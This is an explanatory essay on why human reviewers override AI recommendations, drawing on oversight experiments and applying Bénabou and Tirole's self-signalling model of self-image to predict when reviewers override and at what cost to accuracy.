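# Self-image and reputation as reasons people override AI advice: what Bénabou and Tirole's self-signalling model predicts for human oversight

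## Human review of AI recommendations and the problem of costly overrides

Human review is a safeguard in which an AI system recommends a decision and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Judges work this way with algorithms that score defendants before trial, and radiologists with software that reads X-rays. The safeguard works if the reviewer overrides the AI when it is wrong and accepts its recommendation when it is right. But reviewers often reject recommendations that were better than their own judgement, and economists have recently asked whether concern for their image is part of the reason. People who follow a machine may look, to colleagues or to themselves, as if they had no judgement of their own. In a series of papers from 2002 on, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole formally modelled the idea that people choose actions partly for how those actions affect their view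 of themselves.

An oversight loop is any arrangement in which an AI recommends or acts and a person can accept, change or reject the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. It defines success as the extent to which oversight makes harm rarer or milder. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The powers it requires for overseers include disregarding, overriding and reversing a system's output (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, after a delay that the Council of the EU approved in June 2026 (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*,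 2026). Companies already rely on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 deployed systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

### One decision, step by step

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, gave 450 freelance workers a minimal version of human review. A worker assigns a blurred photograph to one of sixteen categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven, and then sees an AI's answer. If the two answers match, the worker goes on to the next picture. If they differ, the worker must either keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. Almog correctly told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time, and added that it did well on some images people find hard but could miss some that look easy.

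No worker was as accurate alone as the AI. In the group whose use of the AI stayed private, 55% of first answers were right, and 79% were right after workers had the chance to switch. They would have reached 85% by switching at every disagreement. About a quarter of them ended up more accurate than the AI, so the review was useful for some workers.

An override is a reviewer's decision to keep or choose an answer other than the AI's, as when a worker keeps "dog" although the AI's answer is "bear". Reliance is how often a reviewer adopts the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the term "switch fraction" for the same kind of measure. The rate depends on which rounds are counted. Almog's private group switched in 64% of disagreements, but the rate falls to 30.5% when Almog divides by all rounds, because the workers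 and the AI agreed on about half the pictures.

In many workplaces, reviewers see the AI's recommendation before recording their own judgment. A radiologist, for example, might open a scan with the software's reading already displayed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) studied this arrangement in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* because it is common outside the laboratory. However, it makes motives harder to study, because a reviewer who agrees with the AI may have changed their mind or may have thought the same all along.

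### The four outcomes of review

When a person reviews an AI's choice between two options, there are four possible outcomes, because the AI can be right or wrong and the reviewer can accept or override it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) counted all four in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or judging used cars whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable or too high. Each person judged sixteen listings with an AI verdict on the screen, and the experimenters chose the listings so that the AI was right on three quarters of them.

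| | AI right (75% of decisions) | AI wrong (25% of decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | Right acceptance: 54.2% | Wrong acceptance: 15.3% |
| Reviewer overrides | Wrong override: 20.8% | Right override: 9.7% |

Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two thirds of those overrides threw away a correct answer. The definitions of Schoeffer and colleagues turn these shares into a simple sum. Left alone, the AI is right in every case of right acceptance and every case of wrong override. With a reviewer, the final decision is right in every case of right acceptance and every case of right override. Subtracting one from the other gives what the reviewer adds:

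accuracy with review − accuracy of the AI alone = right overrides − wrong overrides

For the car buyers this is 9.7 − 20.8, a loss of 11.1 percentage points, from 75% to 63.9%. A reviewer improves on the AI only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer overrides.

These people had some sense of where the errors lay, since they rejected 39% of the wrong recommendations and 28% of the right ones. But right recommendations were three times as common, so rejecting them lost more accuracy than rejecting wrong ones gained. Overriding 30.5% of the recommendations at random would have given an accuracy of just under 60%. By looking at the photographs and mileage, people did about four percentage points better than that.

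A safety design therefore needs overrides that match the AI's errors, and the override rate alone doesn't show whether they do. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 decisions and a reviewer overrides 25 of them. If those are the 25 errors, every final decision is right. If the reviewer picks them at random, about 62 are right. If they are all correct recommendations, 50 are right. The override rate is 25% in all three cases. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who never overrides may have checked each case carefully or may not have looked.

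Final accuracy can also be misleading. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants a single verdict, and others separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plain display to 66.9% with the fullest one, but the share of the AI's errors that participants caught fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of differences in error-catching between displays, but there was no sign of improvement. Accuracy rose mostly because participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. That is a reasonable trade-off if all mistakes are equally serious, but a poor one if the reviewer is there to stop the rare serious error.

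The sorting works cleanly only when there are two options. In Almog's task, a worker may rightly reject the AI's answer of "bear" and keep their own answer of "dog" when the correct answer is "cat", so both are wrong.

A costly override is one that, given what the reviewer knew, lowered the chance of a right decision, whether or not the decision turned out to be wrong. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 30% chance that an animal is a dog and a 60% chance that it is a bear, as the AI suggests. Keeping "dog" lowers the chance of being right by thirty percentage points, so the override is costly even if the animal turns out to be a dog. Conversely, a doctor may override software for a good reason, such as information about the patient that the software lacked, and still be wrong. That override was not costly. Records from courts and hospitals can therefore show how many overrides turned out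 badly, but not how many were costly. To identify costly overrides, a researcher needs some evidence of what reviewers believed when they chose, or an experiment that changes their motives without changing their information.

### The puzzle

Professionals who override an AI often do worse than the AI would have done. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, cites a study of a pretrial court in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Almog also cites research on managers who overrule hiring algorithms out of personal bias and on radiologists who do no better on average with AI predictions than without them. In other settings, people accept too much. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The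 agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a study of 36 people who felt confident overseeing a coding agent while missing defects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the rejection of correct advice under-reliance and the acceptance of incorrect advice over-reliance. Any explanation of why reviewers override AI advice must be consistent with the fact that, under other conditions, they approve it without enough scrutiny.

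### Signalling, and three reasons to care how an override looks

An act is a signal when people can learn something hidden about the person who does it, because the act is easier for some people than for others. For example, a driver might switch off the satnav in a town she says she knows. She loses almost nothing if she does know the town but risks an hour of wrong turns if she doesn't, so switching it off is evidence that she knows her way. Someone who only half knows the town might be tempted to switch it off for the same reason.

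A driver's reasons for switching off her satnav depend on who is in the car. With an examiner for a taxi firm, she may want the job. With a stranger she will never meet again, she may not want to look lost. When she is alone, she may do it because she likes to think of herself as someone who knows her way around. A reviewer who keeps an answer when an AI disagrees can have any or all of these reasons.

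Ordinary self-interest can explain why concern for pay and career would lead people to override AI advice. Almog's freelancers knew that a hiring specialist would score them and that the scores would guide offers of a second job at double the pay. For some workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. This second group switched in 26.2% of rounds, compared with 30.5% in the first, and was less accurate (76.4% against 79.1%). A worker who expected the specialist to mark him down for relying on the AI could have switched less often simply to improve his chances of getting the second job.

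Other people's opinion can matter even when nothing material depends on it. In the companion experiment, Almog gave the same kind of picture task to 220 people and paid a bonus for accuracy alone. All of them had to join a video call of a minute or two at the end to hear whether they had won the bonus. Half knew that the caller, a member of the research team, would also go over how often they had followed the AI and compare them with the average participant. Although the comparison didn't affect their pay, this half followed the AI less often than the other half, by 4.5 percentage points, and their final accuracy was 2.7 points lower. In both experiments the workers were guarding their social image, which is what other people conclude about them from their actions, but only the freelancers stood to lose money over it.

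Self-image is what a person believes about their own ability, character or values. These beliefs can be uncertain, since nobody can see such traits clearly from the inside. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), a survey of the economics of self-image, builds on the psychological finding that people learn about their own motives partly by watching what they do, as an outsider would. Self-signalling means choosing an act partly because of what one will later infer about oneself from it. Bénabou and Henkel point out that, because this concern is with one's own opinion, it can shape choices that no one else will ever see, and that it can involve competence as well as honesty or discipline. A reviewer working alone might keep her answer of "dog" so that she can go on believing she has a good eye.

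Almog's comparisons were not designed to detect that last motive. They measure what changes when someone else can see a worker's reliance on the AI, but workers in both groups know how much they relied on it. The freelancers in the private group still kept their first answer in 36% of disagreements. Some of that may be to protect their self-image, some may be overconfidence, which is economists' usual explanation, and some was surely good sense about pictures the AI had got wrong. Telling these reasons apart matters considerably in practice, because hiding a reviewer's record from the boss can remove the career motive and the embarrassment, but the reviewer will still remember the choice.

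Bénabou and Tirole's papers of 2002, 2004 and 2011 concern motivation and moral identity, not AI. They address why people remember good news about themselves better than bad, bind themselves with rigid personal rules, and treat some exchanges as unthinkable. Extending the theory to people who review AI recommendations requires two assumptions. The first is that it applies to competence as well as to generosity or honesty, the traits considered in much of the work on moral identity. This is fairly safe, since Bénabou and Henkel count ability and morality as the two areas in which researchers have applied the idea most. The second is that people think agreeing with a machine reflects badly on their own judgement. The original papers provide no support for this. Reviewers might equally take pride in knowing when to listen, and only evidence on reviewers can show which is true.

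## How the self-signalling model works

Bénabou and Tirole presented their main model of self-signalling in *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011). It describes a person who is unsure how much he cares about other people and later judges himself by what he did. *A Cognitive Theory of Identity, Dignity and Taboos* (2006), an early draft, already contained most of the model.

Someone who gives to a beggar in order to think himself generous presumably knows why he gave, so the gift is poor evidence of generosity. Papers from 2003 and 2004 offered different ways around this problem, and the 2011 model follows the 2004 approach.

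### Two earlier answers

Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, discuss a dieter facing a plate of cookies. One cookie will not change her weight, so it is unclear what she gains by refusing it. Their answer is that refusing is good news about her willpower, and she enjoys the news straight away. A person's total utility in their model has two parts:

total utility = outcome utility + weight × (self-esteem after the act − self-esteem before it)

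Outcome utility is what the person gets from the act itself, now or later. Self-esteem is the average of how pleased the person would be to be each possible type, weighted by how likely each type seems. Because self-esteem depends on what an act reveals about the person, a small act can affect it as much as a large one. Someone who takes a dollar from the collection plate when nobody is looking learns that he is a thief, just as he would if he took the whole plate.

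Prelec and Bodner divide the person in two to explain how an act can be news to the person who performs it. The "gut" knows the type and influences the choice, while the conscious mind learns about the type only from the choice. The conscious mind also knows that the wish for good news affects the choice, and allows for this. A man who gives 25 cents can't treat the gift as proof that he cares about the poor, because the good feeling alone would have been worth 25 cents to someone who didn't care.

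People can want good news about themselves for different reasons. Prelec and Bodner imagine two men tempted by a casual affair. Tom doesn't want to be the kind of man who desires one, whereas Harry only wants to believe that he won't have them often. They call Tom's self-signalling intrinsic and Harry's instrumental.

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) modelled self-control using a single mind that forgets instead of a divided mind. A man who tries to stay off drink discovers how strong his will is only when the craving comes. Later he can't recall that strength directly, but he may well remember whether he drank. If he did, he concludes that his will is weak and may not bother to try again, so even a weak-willed man has a reason to hold out the first time. A private resolution can therefore bind someone even though nobody enforces it. Some people take this too far,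 treating every small choice as a test of will and becoming misers or workaholics. Bénabou and Tirole found this more likely when self-confidence is low and excuses are hard to check.

### Feeling, acting and looking back

The 2011 model applies the same idea to moral character. Suppose a friend asks a man to give up his Saturday to help at a food bank. His type is how much he really cares about strangers, and it is either high or low. Before the friend asks, the probability he assigns to being the high type is ρ, his prior self-view. The request makes him feel, for a moment, how much he cares, so he knows his type when he decides.

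He then helps or stays at home. Helping takes time and effort, but it is no more of a burden for the high type than for the low type, because someone who cares gets more out of the day. Some weeks later he thinks about what sort of person he is. With probability λ, the recall probability, he remembers what he felt when his friend asked. Otherwise he remembers only what he did and has to infer his type from that.

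He works back by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let x_H be the probability that the high type acts and x_L the probability that the low type does. Then:

self-view after acting = ρ·x_H / [ρ·x_H + (1−ρ)·x_L]

self-view after not acting = ρ·(1−x_H) / [ρ·(1−x_H) + (1−ρ)·(1−x_L)]

For example, suppose that ρ is 50%, that the high type always helps, and that the low type helps one time in four. A man who remembers helping then gives himself an 80% chance of being the high type. If he remembers staying at home, he knows that he is the low type.

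The formula does not apply to a choice that neither type would make. For such choices, Bénabou and Tirole assume that someone who acts when neither type was expected to will later be sure he is the high type, and that someone who doesn't act when both types were expected to will be sure he is the low type.

Each type acts if the later benefit is at least as large as the cost:

expected later value if he acts − expected later value if he does not ≥ cost of acting

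The expected later value is an average over two cases. With probability λ he will know his true type, and with probability 1−λ he will hold whatever view he infers from the act. The later value can include practical benefits, such as friends he makes at the food bank. In the simplest case he cares only about self-esteem, and a self-view is worth s times the probability he gives to being the high type, where s is salience. If he remembers his type, his self-view is the same whether or not he helped, so that part cancels out. What remains is:

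(1−λ) · s · [self-view after acting − self-view after not acting] ≥ cost of acting

### Why he has to forget

If the man always remembers what he felt, λ is 1 and the left-hand side is zero. He knew his type when he chose, and if he still knows it, he learns nothing new from the act. He would help only if he enjoyed it or got something else from it. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people often talk about keeping their dignity or being "able to live with myself". In their view, a person couldn't make choices for such reasons if he always had full access to his own motives.

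However, he must forget the motive but remember the act. In the 2004 model, λ is also a chance of remembering, but what is remembered is a lapse, and a higher λ makes people more disciplined. In the 2011 model, λ is the chance of remembering the feeling behind the act, and a higher λ makes people act less often for the sake of their self-image. The two results are consistent because people have most reason to manage their self-image when they expect to remember what they did but not why.

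There is some evidence that memory works this way. In 2004 Bénabou and Tirole cited Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's finding that people's later judgements of painful medical procedures differed systematically from what they had reported moment by moment. Bénabou and Tirole also noted that memories of feelings are hard to check and easy to distort in one's own favour, while actions often leave a record. This evidence mostly concerns states such as pain, craving and desire. People may remember the reasons for a considered judgement better than they remember a craving, so λ could be much higher for such judgements.

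The choice must also be free. A man whose employer orders him to the food bank learns nothing about how much he cares. In one version of the 2004 model, strict parents force a child to resist every temptation. The child gets no evidence about its own willpower, and as an adult it may not trust itself enough to try to resist temptation.

### Who acts and who does not

How much the man learns from helping depends on how often each type helps, which depends on how much there is to gain from helping. In an equilibrium, each type makes the choice that is best for him, given how he will later interpret it, and that interpretation is correct given what each type does.

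Suppose s is 10 and λ is 50%. Going from certainty of being the low type to certainty of being the high type is then worth 5 to someone deciding whether to act. Apart from this benefit, helping makes the high type worse off by 1 and the low type worse off by 2. There are three possibilities, depending on ρ.

If ρ is 90%, nobody helps. Helping could raise a man's self-view by at most ten percentage points, which is worth 0.5, less than even the high type gives up by helping. Since neither type helps, he learns nothing about his type from staying at home, and his self-view remains at 90%.

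When the starting self-view is 60%, both types help. If both stayed at home, the high type would gain by helping, because proving himself would raise his self-view by 40 points, which is worth 2 to him, at a cost of 1. But once the high type helps, a low type who stays at home reveals his type, and his self-view falls to zero. Helping keeps it at 60%, which is worth 3 to him and costs 2. Because both types help, neither ends up with a better view of himself than he started with.

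When the prior chance of being the high type is 20%, the high type always helps and the low type sometimes does. If every low type helped, having helped would be worth only 1, less than its cost of 2. If no low type helped, it would be worth 5, and low types would want to help. In equilibrium, low types help 37.5% of the time. A man who remembers helping then thinks there is a 40% chance that he is the high type, and this belief is worth 2, the same as the cost of helping.

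The fourth pattern appears if helping is much harder for the low type. At a cost of 6, he wouldn't help even if doing so would fully convince him that he was the high type. Only the high type helps, as long as ρ is below 80%, so whether someone helps reveals their type.

These four patterns are Proposition 1 of the model. For the self-esteem case, the conditions can be written using one number for each type, k, which is the type's cost divided by (1−λ)·s. This is the rise in self-view that would exactly offset the cost. In the example, k is 0.2 for the high type (k_H) and 0.4 for the low type (k_L).

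| Pattern | Self-view after acting | Self-view after not acting | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment: neither type acts | 1, if anyone did | ρ | ρ is at least 1 − k_H |
| Separation: only the high type acts | 1 | 0 | ρ is below 1 − k_H, and k_L is at least 1 |
| Partial imitation: the high type acts, the low type sometimes does | k_L | 0 | ρ is below both 1 − k_H and k_L, and k_L is below 1 |
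| Universal investment: both types act | ρ | 0, if anyone didn't | ρ is at least k_L but below 1 − k_H |

The word "investment" is Bénabou and Tirole's term for any act that affirms a valued self-view.

The prediction at 90% depends heavily on Bénabou and Tirole's assumption that people end up in the equilibrium where neither type helps, which is better for both types. There is a second equilibrium in which everybody helps. If the man would take a single Saturday at home as proof that he doesn't care, he will help every time, and nothing will happen to correct that harsh rule. Bénabou and Tirole mention that such inferior "self-traps" are possible but leave them out. A real person with a very good opinion of himself might be caught in one and keep proving himself when he has little need to.

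### What makes people act more often

Under Proposition 2, acts of affirmation become more common as λ falls, because the act then influences the later self-view more. In the example, raising λ from 50% to 80% cuts the value of full conviction from 5 to 2. If the prior self-view is 60%, both types stop helping. If it is 20%, the high type still helps but the low type stops imitating him. When λ reaches 90%, neither type helps at any self-view, even though the man will still forget his motives one time in ten. Bénabou and Tirole expect more self-signalling in closed communities, where people seldom meet information that contradicts their self-view.

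People also perform an act more often when it requires less sacrifice. The act becomes weaker evidence as more low types perform it, but people may keep performing it because of what they would conclude about themselves if they stopped. Greater salience has a similar effect, since a person who has just thought about an aspect of himself puts more weight on it. The draft cites an experiment by LeBoeuf and Shafir in which a small reminder of an identity, such as scholar or socialite, shifted people's choices towards it.

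Identity capital, A, is what someone has built up that is worth more if their self-view is true. For the man at the food bank, it might be ten years of volunteering and the friendships that came with it. These are worth more to him if he really cares about the work, so he has more to lose by doubting that he does. In the formula, s becomes s × A. If A starts at 1 in the example, doubling it raises the value of full conviction from 5 to 10. At a prior self-view of 20%, everybody then helps, whereas only half did before.

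Helping may add to the capital, which gives him more reason to help next time. Bénabou and Tirole call this escalating commitment. It can keep people investing when the practical return is very low, as when a farmer keeps the family farm in a bad market. Bénabou and Henkel give the example of workaholism, where a person puts more and more into work while coming to see it as more central to who they are.

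As the prior self-view ρ increases, the share of people who act rises and then falls. In the example, half help when ρ is 20%, three quarters at 30%, everybody from 40% to 80%, and nobody above 80%. People with a low self-view find it hard to convince themselves by acting, because so many others in their position are only imitating. People with a very high self-view don't act because doing so would barely improve it.

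A blow to someone's self-view can therefore make him either more or less likely to help. Suppose the man walks past a person who needed help and thinks less of himself afterwards. If his self-view drops from 90% to 70%, he goes from staying at home to helping for certain. If it drops from 30% to 20%, the overall chance that he helps falls from three quarters to a half. Bénabou and Tirole used this to reconcile experiments that seemed to conflict. People who believe they have harmed somebody become readier to do a good deed, as though repairing a strong self-view. People who have granted a small favour also become readier to grant a large one, which fits a weak self-view that has just received some support. The explanation would be more convincing if the experimenters had measured prior self-views, because without that measure a hill-shaped relationship between self-view and helping can fit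 either result.

The taboos in the title of the 2011 paper are a special case. In many societies, people think it shameful even to consider what they would take in return for a friendship or a vote. Here the act of affirmation is refusing to find out the price, which means the person may miss a good offer. Someone who would have turned down almost any offer loses little by this, while someone who might have accepted loses more, so refusing to look is evidence of loyalty. The person stays ignorant on purpose, because knowing that he had asked would damage his view of himself.

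### Comfort, self-control and who ends up better off

People may want to think well of themselves because it is pleasant or because it is useful. The draft treats these as two versions of the model, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether self-signalling can benefit the person who does it.

In the hedonic version, a person gets pleasure from his self-view. He may simply enjoy thinking of himself as kind, or he may look forward to years with his friends and enjoy the prospect more if he believes that he cares about them. In this version, acts of affirmation always make him worse off on average, judged before he knows his type. If he applies Bayes' rule correctly, the good and bad news he gets from his actions must balance, so his average self-view stays at ρ. In the example with ρ at 60%, everybody helps, at an average cost of 1.4, and nobody's self-view changes. Yet neither type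 can stop on his own, because he would take staying at home as proof that he was the low type.

Bénabou and Tirole conclude that such a person would be better off with a memory he could not influence. They also find that more identity capital can leave him worse off. He expects more friends or achievements to make him happier, but they also give him more to defend, and he may put more into defending them than they are worth.

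This verdict is based only on the man's own welfare, but the people who use the food bank benefit from his Saturday work whatever his motives. It also depends on his self-esteem rising in proportion to his self-view. If the step from 0 to 50% were worth more to him than the step from 50% to 100%, the verdict could change.

In the self-control version, a good self-view is useful because it gets people to do things that are good for them. Suppose the man is deciding whether to take a regular shift at the food bank. The long-run benefit is 6 for the high type and 2 for the low type, and the effort is only 1, so both types should go. But on the morning of the shift, the effort feels like 3. If he has forgotten his type and has a self-view of 20%, he expects a benefit of 2.8 and doesn't go. If an earlier good deed has raised his self-view to 40%, he expects 3.6 and goes.

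The low type also gains from going, since the shift is worth 2 to him and the real burden is 1. If he had known for certain that he was the low type, he would have stayed in bed. The average self-view is still fixed, but his behaviour changes at a threshold, so acts that move people across it can do more good than harm. Bénabou and Tirole show that under certain conditions a person with weak willpower is better off when he can influence his own beliefs.

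Confidence helps with self-control when talent makes effort more productive, as it does for a talented entrepreneur. But when talent substitutes for effort, confidence makes the self-control problem worse by leading people to take less care. A driver who believes he has excellent reflexes may drive faster, and someone who believes he has good genes may look after his health less.

Both versions predict that people act more often when they are less likely to remember their motives and when acting requires less sacrifice, and both produce the hill-shaped pattern. Only the hedonic version predicts the effects of salience and identity capital. In the pure self-control version, a good self-view is valuable for the effort it will produce later, and that value does not depend on how much identity capital the person already has. Finding that people with more identity capital did more to affirm their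 self-view would therefore be some evidence that comfort was part of the reason.

### Other ways to keep a good self-view

People can protect a self-view in other ways besides acting. Bénabou and Henkel place self-signalling in a wider framework of four periods. A person may avoid information before he has any, as a patient does who puts off a medical test. If he already suspects the answer, he may avoid having it confirmed. He may later remember good news better than bad, or give it too much weight when he revises his beliefs. He then chooses an act based on the resulting self-view, and afterwards he may forget the state of mind behind it and infer his type from what he did. This last step is the self-signalling of the 2011 model, and Bénabou and Henkel refer readers to that paper for the formal details.

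The framework also includes a social reason for wanting a good self-view. People can convince others of their qualities more easily if they believe in those qualities themselves. A person could therefore work on his self-image in private partly to improve his social image, which makes the two motives harder to separate.

In the basic 2011 model, the man can't choose how likely he is to remember what he felt. (In Bénabou and Tirole's 2002 model, by contrast, people can suppress bad news with some effort.) He knows that he sometimes acts to impress himself, and he allows for this when he looks back. Bénabou and Henkel think that many people are at least partly naive about this. Someone who takes his memories at face value can end up with a self-view that is too high on average, which the man in the 2011 model never does. Bénabou and Tirole expected such naivety to strengthen the model's predictions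 about behaviour, since an act is more persuasive to someone who doesn't allow for the motive behind it. The model's conclusion about welfare could change, because a naive person may get a better opinion of himself in return for what he gives up.

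## What the model predicts for a reviewer who disagrees with an AI

Suppose a reviewer has labelled a blurred photograph "dog" and the AI's answer is "bear". In Bénabou and Tirole's terms, her type is whether her judgement is good or poor when she works alone. Overriding the AI affirms a valued self-view, as helping at the food bank did, and accepting its answer is the equivalent of staying at home. She gives up accuracy by overriding, but a good reviewer gives up less because she is more likely to be right when she and the AI disagree, so an override can be evidence of good judgement. Weitzner's *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a similar choice with an outside observer in place of the reviewer's later self.

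When the reviewer decides, she may sense that "dog" is little more than a guess. A month later she remembers that she stuck to her answer, but not how unsure she felt. Software can make this more likely. Almog points out that AI recommendations, unlike a colleague's advice in a meeting, leave a durable record that is easy to audit. The record shows whether she followed the AI, but it includes her confidence only if the system prompted her to enter it.

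The weakest step in applying the model to a reviewer is the inference from her doubt to her type. A man who feels no wish to help a stranger learns something about how much he cares about strangers. But good radiologists also feel unsure about hard scans, so a radiologist learns little about her ability from her doubt about one scan. The model requires her to know, when she chooses, whether she tends to be right in such disagreements. She might learn that from feeling out of her depth on case after case, but not from a single moment of hesitation.

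### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. When a good reviewer disagrees with the AI, the AI is right 50% of the time, she is right 45%, and both are wrong 5%. When a poor reviewer disagrees with it, the AI is right 65% of the time and she is right 35%. Overriding therefore lowers the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points for a good reviewer and 30 for a poor one.

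If salience, s, is 0.5, a reviewer values being sure she is a good reviewer rather than a poor one as much as a 50-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting this decision right. If the recall probability, λ, is 0.2, she later remembers her doubts one time in five. With these values, the most she can gain by changing her later self-view is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5, or 0.4.

A good reviewer needs an override to raise her self-view by at least 0.05/0.4, or 12.5 percentage points, and a poor one needs a rise of 75 points. Putting these two numbers into the conditions from the 2011 model gives the following pattern, where ρ is the reviewer's prior self-view:

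- While ρ is below 0.75, good reviewers always override, and poor ones do so with probability ρ/[3(1−ρ)].
- From 0.75 up to 0.875, both types always override.
- Above 0.875, neither type overrides, because there is too little left to prove.

The next table shows how this affects accuracy on disagreements if reviewers' self-views are right on average, so that half of those with a ρ of 50% really are good.

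| Prior self-view (ρ) | Poor reviewers who override | All disagreements overridden | Accuracy | Accuracy if everyone accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 33% | 57.5% | 61.25% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 43% | 53% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

The last column falls as ρ rises because the AI is right less often when it disagrees with a good reviewer.

In an example with 600 disagreements and a self-view of 50%, good reviewers handle 300 cases, override the AI every time and are right in 135. Poor reviewers handle the other 300. They override the AI in 100 and are right in 35 of those, and they accept its answer in 200 and are right in 130. In total, the reviewers are right in 300 cases, or 50%. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have been right in 345. Of the 45 right answers lost, 30 come from the 100 cases in which a poor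 reviewer imitated a good one by overriding the AI.

Every override in this example makes a correct decision less likely, including those by good reviewers. A good reviewer knows that the AI is slightly more likely to be right. She overrides anyway, because if she accepted its answer and later forgot how she had felt, she would conclude that her judgement was poor.

If λ rises to 0.5, the largest gain falls to 0.25, which is less than the 0.30 a poor reviewer loses by overriding. Poor reviewers then stop overriding. Good reviewers continue while their self-view is below 0.8, because overriding loses them so little. At a self-view of 0.5, reviewers override in half of disagreements, and accuracy is 55%. Better memory therefore removes the most damaging overrides first, since poor reviewers stop as soon as λ reaches 0.4, whereas good ones with a self-view of 0.5 continue until it reaches 0.8.

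### Secure experts and the strength of the AI

In the example, reviewers who are almost sure of their own ability never override the AI. This may seem odd, because people usually expect confident experts to be the ones who ignore it. The result depends on the assumption that when the AI and a reviewer disagree, the AI is more likely to be right, even if the reviewer is good.

Suppose we swap the figures for good reviewers, so that they are right in 50% of disagreements and the AI in 45%. A good reviewer then gains accuracy by overriding, so she overrides whatever her self-view. Accepting the AI's answer reveals that a reviewer is poor, so poor reviewers still have a reason to imitate good ones by overriding. The share of disagreements that end in an override rises with ρ until it reaches 100% at ρ = 0.75, then stays there instead of falling as it did before.

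Whether these overrides do harm depends on who makes them. At a self-view of 90%, all reviewers override and are right 48.5% of the time, compared with 47% if they all accepted. At 50%, image concerns make a third of poor reviewers override, and accuracy is 52.5%, compared with 57.5% if good reviewers overrode and poor ones accepted.

The larger the AI's lead over good reviewers, the fewer reviewers override it to protect their self-image. Overriding stops when a reviewer's self-view is above 1 − L/0.4, where L is the AI's lead as a fraction. This threshold is 87.5% with a lead of five points and 50% with a lead of twenty. With a lead of forty points or more, nobody overrides for this reason, because the loss from overriding would outweigh even the best possible opinion of oneself.

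Some published gaps are larger than that. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a test of the company's diagnostic system and doctors on simulated cases. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

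These scores cover all cases, but the model needs the gap on disagreements. When a doctor and an AI give the same diagnosis, they are both right or both wrong, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from cases where they differ:

gap on disagreements = overall gap / share of cases on which they disagree

Suppose an average doctor had reviewed the system's answers on the emergency cases. Since their accuracy rates of 80% and 47% add to 127%, both must have been right in at least 27% of cases, so they disagreed in at most 73%. The system's lead on those disagreements was therefore at least 33/73, or about 45 percentage points. On the difficult cases, the same calculation gives a lead of at least 58 points. If good doctors trailed by this much and knew it, the reviewers in the worked example would never override.

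Good doctors would presumably trail the AI by less than average ones. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft compared its system with individual doctors, not specialist teams. A specialist who has examined the patient may also have information that no simulated case contains. The gap may be smaller in other tests. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency cases. Where an AI only matches the average doctor, better doctors outperform it, and the self-signalling model gives them no reason to stop overriding it when they feel secure.

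A reviewer's choice also depends on how much more accurate than her she believes the AI is. A judge who wrongly thinks he is better than the algorithm sees no harm in overriding it, however secure he is. A researcher looking for the hill therefore has to ask reviewers how accurate they think the AI is, or tell them, as Almog did. Even then the drop at the top may not appear, because this model, like the original, has a second equilibrium in which everyone overrides. If a reviewer with a self-view of 90% would take a single acceptance as proof of poor judgement, she would lose 0.36 in self-image by accepting, which is more than the 0.30 a poor reviewer gains by it.

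### What should change how often people override

The model also predicts how overriding changes with conditions. The figures below use the original example, in which the AI is five points ahead of good reviewers.

| Change | What it alters in the model | Disagreements overridden |
|---|---|---|
| The system later reminds the reviewer how unsure she was | λ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 67% → 50% |
| A wrong answer does twice as much harm | Both costs double | 67% → 50% |
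| She has twice as much invested in being a good judge | Identity capital, A, doubles | 67% → 100% |
| She becomes more senior and more confident | ρ rises from 50% to 90% | 67% → 0% |
| She becomes more senior, more confident and more invested | ρ rises to 90% and A doubles | 67% → 100% |
| A secure reviewer's confidence takes a knock | ρ falls from 90% to 80% | 0% → 100% |
| A less secure reviewer's confidence takes a knock | ρ falls from 50% to 30% | 67% → 40% |

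The first row concerns feedback about the reviewer's state of mind. A note such as "you were 30% sure when you kept this answer" makes the override weaker evidence of good judgement. Most feedback in practice is about whether people were right, which the basic model leaves out.

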